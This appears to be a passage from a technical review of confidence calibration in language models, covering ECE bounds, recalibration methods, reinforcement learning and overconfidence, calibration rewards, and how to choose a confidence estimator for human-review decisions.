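Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model can be too accurate to calibrate. They use two measures for questions with k options. Top-answer ECE compares the probability of the chosen option with accuracy. Class-wise ECE makes a similar comparison for each option letter, where p(j) is the model's probability for option j:

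class-wise ECE = average of (1/k) × Σ |P(j is right | p(j)) − p(j)|

The theory starts from a target model, defined as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Its accuracy is a\* and its probabilities are p\*. The target calibration error (TCE) of another model is its average distance from the target:

TCE = average of (1/k) × Σ |p\*(j) − p(j)|

For models with accuracy a, the paper proves three bounds:

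- TCE ≥ C × |a\* − a|, where C is a constant above 0 and at most 1.
- TCE ≤ 2 × |a\* − a| for at least one model with that accuracy.
- Class-wise ECE ≤ TCE.

Below a\*, a model is in the "calibratable regime", where its ECE can be zero. Above a\*, it is in the "non-calibratable regime", where

0 < ECE ≤ 2 × (a − a\*)

If the threshold were 60%, for example, a well-trained model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE above zero and no higher than 0.20.

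The bounds do not prove the most important part of the claim, that ECE must be above zero in the upper regime. The first bound keeps TCE away from zero, but ECE can be smaller than TCE. That part follows only from the definition of the target, because a more accurate model with zero ECE would itself have been the target. How much the claim matters therefore depends on how high the threshold is, which Xiao and colleagues do not determine.

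The assumptions behind these bounds are also a problem. The first two bounds assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could give the right answer a probability of 1 on every question, so the threshold would be 100% and no model could exceed it. The third bound's proof treats p\* as the true probability of each answer to each question. Calibration is a much weaker condition, because it only requires a model to match the frequencies over all questions that receive the same probability.

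### Zero calibration error without losing accuracy

Setting the confidence of every answer to the model's overall accuracy, a, brings top-answer ECE to zero at any accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the developer assigns the chosen option probability a and divides the rest equally among the other options. As long as the model does better than guessing, the chosen option still has the highest probability, so the model's answers don't change.

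Class-wise ECE is a harder test, because a model may be right more often when it picks one letter than another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each:

| Letter chosen | Questions | Correct | Constant confidence | Confidence set per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With a constant confidence of 0.8, top-answer ECE is zero but class-wise ECE is 0.1. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) warns that measures can disagree in this way, making the phrase "perfect calibration" ambiguous. Setting the confidence separately for each letter brings both measures to zero, again without changing any answers.

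The same repair works for k options. Whenever the model picks option i, the developer sets the probability of each option j to the fraction of those questions on which j was right. These probabilities match the actual frequencies for every option. Option i keeps the highest probability unless another option is right more often on those questions, in which case switching to that option makes the model more accurate. A developer therefore doesn't have to give up accuracy for calibration under either definition of ECE.

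Xiao and colleagues' limit can still apply when confidence must come directly from the probabilities of a particular kind of model, with no correction afterwards. The limit is on what training the model's own weights can achieve, so it doesn't apply to a developer who can adjust the scores.

Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy makes top-answer ECE zero, but it's a poor correction because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) describes calibration alone as "cheap", and a constant confidence does need few labels. If the constant is the average of N labels, its expected squared calibration error is at most 1/(4N), so 1,000 labels are enough for a typical error of 0.016 or less. A better correction replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of the answers that received it. This also makes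 top-answer ECE zero, and it keeps the model's ranking of answers if accuracy rises with confidence. It needs more labels, because the developer has to estimate accuracy at many values instead of one.

### Fine-tuning and its apparent trade-off

Xiao and colleagues tested their ideas on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other sets, then tested it on 2,000 more from the same sets. One version learned only to produce the right letter. The other also learned to predict the text of the question, with a penalty for calibration error. The table gives accuracy first and top-answer ECE second:

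| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Letter only | Question text and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 62% / 0.195 | 62% / 0.113 | 64% / 0.024 | 83% / 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43% / 0.142 | 43% / 0.060 | 45% / 0.038 | 60% / 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62% / 0.156 | 62% / 0.067 | 66% / 0.054 | 85% / 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% / 0.201 | 63% / 0.080 | 65% / 0.065 | 83% / 0.098 |

Training on the letter alone cut ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that the overconfidence in these models was reversible. However, temperature scaling gave a lower class-wise ECE than letter-only training for all four models on the same test questions.

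The second version was far more accurate but less well calibrated, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a move into the non-calibratable regime. But the two versions were almost equally accurate on a fourth question set, which neither had trained on, so the second version must have learned something specific to the three training sets. Overlap between training and test questions could explain the accuracy gain.

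Varying the weight of the calibration penalty also gives little evidence that better calibration requires lower accuracy. Without the penalty, the four models were 83 to 91% accurate, with ECEs of 0.088 to 0.122. The weight used in the table lowered three models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points and barely changed their ECE. Less than half that weight made ECE worse for all four models than no penalty at all. Nearly doubling the table's weight lowered ECE in most cases but reduced accuracy to below 50%. This shows that the penalty worked badly. Without it, the Llama model was right 90% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.90 would have removed its calibration error without changing its answers.

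### Training for likelihood and training for reward

Reinforcement learning may cause overconfidence, as may training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) contrasts this with training on example texts, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in those texts.

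Suppose that answer A is right for 70% of the questions that look alike to a model, B is right for the other 30%, and the model answers A with probability π. Training on examples of right answers maximises

0.7 × ln π + 0.3 × ln(1 − π)

which is highest at π = 0.7, the calibrated value. A reward of 1 for each right answer has the expected value

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

which is highest at π = 1. The best strategy is always to answer A, so the answer probability approaches 100% while accuracy stays at 70%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise describes overconfidence as a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct.

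This would explain why answer probabilities are often close to 1 in accurate models. Xie and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, using the model's yes-or-no judgement of its own answer for the open-ended tasks. These are some of their results at high accuracy, with the ECE of a model that is always 100% confident for comparison:

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
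|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, school arithmetic | 96.4% | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 12B, school arithmetic | 92.9% | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 4B, school arithmetic | 92.5% | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 30B, true-or-false questions | 89.1% | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| GLM-4 9B, true-or-false questions | 88.3% | 0.037 | 0.117 |

The Qwen3 models' confidence is close to 100% on almost every answer. GLM-4 has a much lower calibration error at nearly the same accuracy, so high accuracy does not make overconfidence inevitable.

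To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B further on seven tasks. Training on examples reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. For tasks that need reasoning, the examples were the model's own correct solutions. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the model learned from its own solutions, but fell to 83.1% when it learned from the original ones. The training data included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, and the tests covered the same seven tasks, so part of the improvement comes from labelled answers, as it does for a separate trained estimator.

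Reinforcement learning may preserve existing overconfidence more than it creates it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning were about 3% more accurate than models trained on examples, but most of their confidence scores stayed near 1, almost unchanged from before. Rewards for correctness act directly on answer probabilities, but only indirectly on the confidence a model states when asked. Some recent models are underconfident when they state a number, so a model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily rise towards 1 when its token probabilities do.

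### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Another cause is that models report more confidence in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures this effect by showing each MMLU option either as the model's answer or as the user's. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was higher by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for phrases such as "very high". The effect varied greatly between models, and for stated percentages it was 0.35 in Qwen3 30B but less than 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B.

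To reduce overconfidence, the paper proposes presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

Presenting a model's answers as the user's could easily backfire at high accuracy. The experiment tested all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. A model that is right 95% of the time is overconfident by at most 5 points. If this method lowered its confidence uniformly by 18 points, it would be underconfident by at least 13.

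### Ten errors in a thousand

Correcting a model's confidence requires examples of its mistakes, and an accurate model makes few. The standard error of a measured accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/N). For 1,000 labelled answers:

| Accuracy | Errors | Standard error | Standard error relative to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1.5 points | 4% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.7 points | 14% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.3 points | 31% |

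As accuracy rises, the accuracy estimate becomes more precise in percentage points but much less precise relative to the error rate. If a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for its true error rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer can therefore set average confidence to within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy and still not know whether the model is wrong once in 200 answers or once in 55.

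Fitting the shape of a correction is harder than fitting its level. Suppose the developer sorts the 1,000 answers by confidence into ten groups of 100. At 95% accuracy, a typical group has five errors. At 99% it has one, and a group with that error rate has a 37% chance of containing none. A flexible correction would then assign that group 100% confidence because of luck. A function with one or two fitted numbers, such as temperature or Platt scaling, is safer because it pools the errors from all groups, although its shape can be wrong.

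To check the result, the developer needs additional labeled answers that they did not use for fitting. At 99% accuracy, splitting the 1,000 answers in half leaves about five errors for fitting and five for checking.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives how precisely anyone can measure calibration error from randomly chosen answers when confidence clusters near the model's accuracy. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the uncertainty in the worst case is

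(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the error rate, m is the number of labelled answers and L limits how quickly miscalibration can change from one confidence value to the next. With L = 1 and 1,000 answers, this is 0.037 at 95% accuracy and 0.022 at 99%. Average overconfidence can be at most 0.05 and 0.01 in these two cases. At 99% accuracy, the uncertainty is thus about twice the largest possible overconfidence. Making the uncertainty as small as the error rate takes 1/ε² labels, which is 400 at 95% accuracy and 10,000 at 99%.

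These are worst-case figures, and a developer who assumes a simple shape for the miscalibration can do better. Choosing which confidence values to label also helps, improving the rate to √(ε/m), or 0.007 and 0.003 in the two examples.

Wang shows that more unlabelled answers cannot substitute for labelled ones. A model that states 95% on every question produces the same output whether it is right 95% or 75% of the time, so nobody can distinguish the two cases from the output without knowing the correct answers.

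### One temperature for medical questions

When errors are plentiful, a single fitted number can remove most overconfidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models with 7 billion parameters in November, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. She fitted a temperature T on half of the questions and measured ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits:

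| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43% | 0.92 | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.62 | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.58 |

Temperature scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Across all four rows, the temperature needed was larger where the original calibration error was larger, so the temperatures are weak evidence of how accuracy itself affects the correction needed. The more accurate model, Qwen2.5, needed the larger temperatures, but each model also needed a larger temperature on the question set where it was less accurate.

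Mariya warns that confidence scores can have a low ECE after scaling and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Jais's AUROC is close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and after scaling, 98% of its confidences on the Arabic questions fell into two neighbouring bins, with averages of 0.27 and 0.33. Scaling had calibrated the model by giving almost all its answers similarly low confidence. If Jais answered only the 20% of Arabic questions on which its confidence was highest, its error rate would fall from 69% to 54%. For Qwen2.5 on the English questions, the same rule would reduce the error rate from 44% to 10%.

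All four accuracies are far below the range where errors are rare, so the study doesn't show that temperature scaling works equally well for highly accurate models. One of the random splits suggests it may not. In that split, Qwen2.5's most confident English answers had an average confidence of 0.83 after scaling but were right 92% of the time. The temperature that corrected the model overall had made it underconfident on the questions it answered best.

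### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards for correctness encourage overconfidence, a developer can change the reward. A method called RLCR, from Mehul Damani and colleagues, has the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so the model still gains by being more accurate, and the ideal solution involves no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals nevertheless pull the model's weights in conflicting directions during training, and proposes DCPO, a method that optimises them separately.

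Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified another obstacle in September. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model actually states, and the three models they examined stated less than 50% in fewer than one response in 20. The push towards a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

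push towards value i = π(i) × (reward for i − average reward)

where π(i) is the probability that the model states value i. Suppose the right confidence is 0.3 and the model chooses only between 0.3 and 0.95. If it states 0.3 on 1% of occasions, the push towards 0.3 is 0.004. If it states each value half the time, the push is 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

After RLCR training, the confidence of Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, still varied too little with difficulty. The model's accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

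Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The model answers each of about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and its own mark. With a success rate of 60%, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one, which still averages 0.6 over all responses.
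3. The training set includes equally many examples of every target value, so that the model learns to use the whole scale.
4. The model learns the reasoning and answer only from correct responses, but learns the confidence from all of them.

These are the average results for Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions:

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
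|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness | 64% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.142 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The combination was more accurate than training for correctness alone and had a much lower ECE. This is the best direct evidence that improving accuracy doesn't have to worsen calibration. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other calibration rewards, including DCPO. The model was still less well calibrated on subjects outside its training, where the lowest average ECE was 0.173, from DCPO after CalibSFT.

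Averages over many sets hide what happens at high accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems that Qwen3 8B answered with about 90% accuracy after reinforcement learning, ECE was 0.084 with a reward for correctness, 0.075 with RLCR and 0.039 with CalibSFT and RLCR. The results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, are less encouraging:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
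| None | 94.4% | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| Reward for correctness | 94.7% | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT alone | 94.6% | 0.306 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 94.9% | 0.056 | 0.79 |
| DCPO | 94.6% | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 94.8% | 0.028 | 0.82 |

At about 95% accuracy, overconfidence alone can't raise ECE much above 0.05. The ECE of 0.306 after CalibSFT alone must therefore come mostly from underconfidence, with an average confidence of around 64%. Of the eleven versions that Wang and colleagues trained for calibration, ten had a higher ECE on these easy problems than the original model. Only CalibSFT followed by RLCR had a lower one, by 0.006, which is about one standard error of an accuracy measured on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. That version improved AUROC much more, from 0.68 to 0.82. The original model's average confidence was already close to its accuracy, but the trained model was far better at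 giving its few wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

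## Choosing a confidence estimator for a deployment

After the best training, Qwen3 8B separated right from wrong answers more sharply on school arithmetic. Such an improvement helps only if someone treats low-confidence answers differently. Suppose a company collects 10,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time. Reviewing an answer costs 1 and catches any error in it, while each missed error costs 25.

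If an answer has probability q of being correct, trusting it costs 25 × (1 − q) on average. Reviewing it is cheaper when

25 × (1 − q) > 1, or q < 0.96

The company should therefore review every answer with a calibrated confidence below 96%. Applying this threshold to different scores gives:

| Confidence score | Reviewed | Errors missed | Cost | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, trust everything | 0 | 500 | 12,500 | – | – |
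| Base rate, 0.95 for every answer | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated, 0.80 for 1,000 answers and 0.967 for the rest | 1,000 | 300 | 8,500 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Inflated, 0.97 and 0.99 for the same two groups | 0 | 500 | 12,500 | 0.038 | 0.66 |

The calibrated score puts 40% of the errors in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers, so the company catches 200 errors with 1,000 reviews. Inflating the score keeps the answers in the same order but raises every score above 96%, so the company reviews nothing. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish the calibrated score from giving every answer the base rate, and AUROC does not distinguish it from the inflated score. If a score ranked every wrong answer below every right one and the threshold fell between them, the company would catch all 500 errors with 500 reviews.

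Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a more general rule, which is to review when

q < 1 − r − c / L

where c is the cost of a review, L is the loss from an error and r is the probability that an answer is still wrong after review. If r is 1%, the threshold falls to 0.95. Reviewing all 10,000 answers then costs 12,500, the same as reviewing none.

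### What to optimise

Researchers disagree about which property of a confidence score matters most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue for calibration. They found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it uses only the ranking of the scores, while a program with a fixed threshold depends on their values. But their opening example is about discrimination. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, they prefer the one that flags its errors, and calibration alone does not guarantee that a model will do this.

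Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for choosing an estimator by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate among the answers it gives down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or more. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Meyer and colleagues found higher values for two current models, but from very few errors. Yona and colleagues advise against reporting AUROC alone, because it doesn't show how many correct answers must be withheld to reach a particular error rate, and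 recommend plotting the whole trade-off.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, start from the decision instead. Their recommendations, translated to reviewing answers, are:

| Decision | Threshold or number of reviews known | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer decided separately | Cost at that threshold | Brier score or log-loss |
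| Fixed number of reviews | Share of reviewed answers that are wrong | AUROC |

This settles much of the disagreement. The company in the example knows its threshold, so it should compare costs. If it instead had time for exactly 1,000 reviews, the inflated score would work as well as the calibrated one, because the company would review the same 1,000 answers with either.

Calibration becomes important again when some errors do more harm than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that allocation of a limited review budget should take account of impact and review cost as well as the risk of error. For example, an answer with a 5% chance of an error that causes a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 5. Reviewers should check it before an answer with a 15% chance of an error that causes a loss of 25, which has an expected loss of 3.75. Ranking by confidence alone would reverse this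 order.

When the threshold is unknown, the Brier score is a reasonable substitute because it equals, up to a constant factor, the average decision cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Most of those thresholds are irrelevant to a company that reviews answers below 96%. In the example, the Brier scores are 0.0475 for the base rate, 0.0450 for the calibrated score and 0.0484 for the inflated one. This ranking matches that of the corresponding costs, which are 10,000, 8,500 and 12,500, but the differences in Brier score look trivial by comparison. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the score that averages only over plausible thresholds.

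### BAS, a score based on decisions

In April, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which also averages over thresholds but penalises confident errors much more heavily. It assumes that a system either gives an answer or withholds it. At threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −t / (1 − t), and withholding scores 0. The expected score for answering is therefore at least as high as for withholding if the answer's probability of being correct is at least t.

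At t = 0.96 the loss is 24, which matches the review example. Trusting a right answer saves the review cost of 1, and trusting a wrong one costs 25 instead of 1, a net loss of 24.

Suppose the system gives an answer whenever its confidence s is at least t. Averaging the earnings over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

correct answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

BAS is the mean of these values over all answers. Its maximum is 1, and it has no minimum. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, where a wrong answer scores −8.21.

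An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

The slope of the expected BAS with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − s), which is zero at s = p. BAS therefore rewards confidence that matches the true probability of being correct, as the Brier score and log-loss do, but it penalizes underconfidence less. For one right and one wrong answer, the average BAS is −2.45 if both have a confidence of 0.999 and about zero if both have 0.001. The average log-loss is 3.45 in both cases.

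Wu and colleagues asked 12 models to state a confidence with each answer. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, are well behind the current best. MedQA consists of medical exam questions with answer options, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts. Half of the models are shown here:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | MedQA BAS | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
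| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 0.026 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 0.033 | 0.76 | 18% | 0.490 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.035 | 0.70 | 21% | 0.705 | −1.30 |
| Mistral Medium | 85% | 0.064 | 0.57 | 20% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.036 | 0.57 | 19% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 0.142 | 0.39 | 9% | 0.841 | −3.63 |

Across all 12 models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.026 to 0.142 on MedQA and from 0.490 to 0.842 on SimpleQA. Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA, where it would have scored higher by withholding every answer.

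Accuracy explains much of this contrast. If GPT-4o's confidence on SimpleQA was too high throughout, that confidence averaged about 92%, nearly the same as the model's accuracy on MedQA. A model that was about 92% confident in every answer would have produced both results. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence averaged about 67% on SimpleQA. This was lower than its confidence on MedQA, but its accuracy was 74 points lower.

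Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA but very different BAS, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. Whether that matters depends on the threshold. In the review example, wrong answers with confidences of 0.97 and 0.9999 each cost 25, although BAS scores them −2.54 and −8.21. BAS suits a public benchmark whose readers have different and unknown costs, but a company that knows what each error costs should calculate its total cost directly.

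Wu and colleagues also tried two remedies on SimpleQA. They first asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the most probable. This needs no extra model call, and it improved BAS for all five models they tested. Llama 3.3's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. They also tried isotonic regression on labelled answers, which raised Llama's BAS to 0.024. Giving every answer a confidence of 19.4%, Llama's base rate of correct answers, would have scored 0.020, so nearly all of that gain came from lowering overall confidence. Such a correction needs few labels. For GPT-OSS-120B, 50 labelled answers reduced ECE to 0.063 and 1,000 reduced it to 0.060, while ten left it at 0.239.

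### Scores with few distinct values

A threshold can separate two answers only if their confidence scores differ. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, published in August 2026, Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values and gave more than half of its classifications exactly 95%. Withholding the least confident 23.6% of classifications left the rest with an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold withheld 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%. A user who needed 98% accuracy therefore had to withhold another 16% of the classifications, even though the first threshold was only 0.1 points short.

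Other models have the same problem. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no tasks, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and task set. Stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of six. Recalibration cannot add levels, because it maps equal scores to equal scores.

With so few confidence levels, a small error in one of them can change the decision for every answer at that level. Suppose the model in the review example states 95% instead of 96.7% for its 9,000 better answers. ECE is only 0.015, but the company now reviews everything and pays 10,000 instead of 8,500. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapted a Qwen model's confidence to harder mathematics problems, and its highest value fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a threshold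 of 0.90, the share of accepted answers dropped from 73% to zero.

A developer with labelled answers can avoid this by choosing the threshold with the lowest measured cost instead of using the formula. Eight distinct values allow only nine policies, which are easy to try. In the example, any threshold above 0.80 and up to 0.95 brings the cost back to 8,500. Dey and colleagues compared the two approaches on one score in 24 settings, with equal numbers of labels. In 23 of them, thresholds fitted directly to the original score had a lower average review cost than thresholds based on their recalibration method.

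Finer scores are another solution, but asking the model for more decimals does not produce them. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six of their tests. Token probabilities work better. If a model writes its confidence as two digits, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* replaces each digit with its average under the model's probabilities:

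confidence in % = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Weighting each possible digit by its probability gives a finer-grained confidence score. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is certainly 5, the score is 88 + 5 = 93. With this method, Qwen3-32B produced at least 630 distinct scores on every task, and a user who needed 98% accuracy on the film reviews had to withhold only 28.1% of answers. Averaged over four tasks, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE did not change, so the benefit is mainly a wider choice of thresholds.

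Sparse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Methods are often compared by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers withheld. If a method has only a few possible thresholds, drawing straight lines between them credits it for thresholds that nobody can set. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when the curve was drawn with straight lines, with an area of 0.808, but last when it was drawn correctly, with steps, with an area of 0.683.

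### A selection procedure

After testing ten estimators, Xia and colleagues found none that was best overall and concluded that the choice depends on the application. A developer therefore has to run a comparison on the task itself:

1. Mark a random sample of the model's answers and calculate its accuracy. Then work out the cost of reviewing everything and of reviewing nothing. The cheaper of the two is the cost an estimator has to beat.
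2. List the available signals. Text alone allows stated confidence and, at several times the cost, sampling agreement. Token probabilities add answer probability and P(True), activations allow probes, and labelled answers allow recalibration and trained classifiers.
3. Apply every candidate to the same answers, so that differences in accuracy can't distort the comparison, and calculate AUROC.
4. Recalibrate the candidates and choose their thresholds on one part of the labelled answers. Compare their decision costs on another part.
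5. After launch, keep marking a small random sample of the answers that the system trusts, and repeat the comparison when accuracy changes.

The prompt that asks for confidence should leave out the costs of errors. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers gave worse probabilities when the prompt said that one kind of error was ten times as costly as the other. All four had a lower loss when the prompt used equal costs and code applied the same threshold to the resulting probabilities. Even then, the system approved at most 2.25% of the code changes, so the probabilities were still not good enough for that threshold.

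Several candidates will often have similar costs. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of household robots that must decide whether to act, ask or refuse, uses a sensible method to choose among them. It compares 120 combinations of estimator and decision rule by cross-validated cost, keeps those within one standard error of the best, and picks the one that needs the fewest model calls.

Combining more signals does not always improve a confidence estimate. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5's own score and 0.783 after a procedure that combined it with other signals, although 200 cases are too few to show that the combination did harm. If a trained estimator outperforms the simple score, the developer should use it directly where possible, rather than just using it to recalibrate a simpler score. When Dey and colleagues used one just for recalibration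 on a set of true-or-false questions, they lost part of the benefit for all four models they tested, with Brier scores 0.012 to 0.017 higher than with direct use.

The final check should cover the chosen threshold and important groups of questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds for a range of target error rates and measures how far the actual rates on new answers are from the targets. ECE can miss these gaps, and a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration within a group. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a multilingual model that classified Portuguese requests had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times.

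A change in accuracy can make a good policy useless even if the costs, and therefore the threshold, stay the same. Suppose a new model raises accuracy in the review example to 99%, and the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers still contains 40% of the errors. That tenth is now 96% accurate. Reviewing it costs 1,000 and prevents 40 errors worth 1,000, so the company gains nothing. Scores trained on the old model would also be at the wrong level until the developer corrected them for the new accuracy.

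### What changes with accuracy

At an accuracy of 40%, the company in the example would pay 150,000 if it reviewed nothing and 10,000 if it reviewed everything. A perfect score would reduce the 10,000 to 6,000. A real score saves money compared with reviewing everything only if it can identify a group of answers that is at least 96% accurate, so the developer should first check the answers it ranks highest.

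Labelled answers help most when accuracy is this low. The evidence for this is strong, because untrained scores were far too high in many studies, and a small trained classifier or a simple recalibration removed most of the error. The evidence for any particular trained estimator is weak. Calib-1 led only narrowly at this level in Xia and colleagues' ranking across three accuracy ranges. If no labels are available, sampling agreement is the best starting point, based on the results of Yang and colleagues, but its calibration error is still too large for a threshold of 96%.

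At 50 to 70% accuracy, 1,000 labelled answers contain 300 to 500 errors, enough to fit and compare several estimators. The developer should compare answer probability, sampling agreement and a trained classifier. No study gives a good reason to prefer one of them in advance, since the estimator that ranked first at this level in the three-range ranking probably did so because of faulty scaling. There is a much stronger case for recalibrating whichever estimator the developer chooses.

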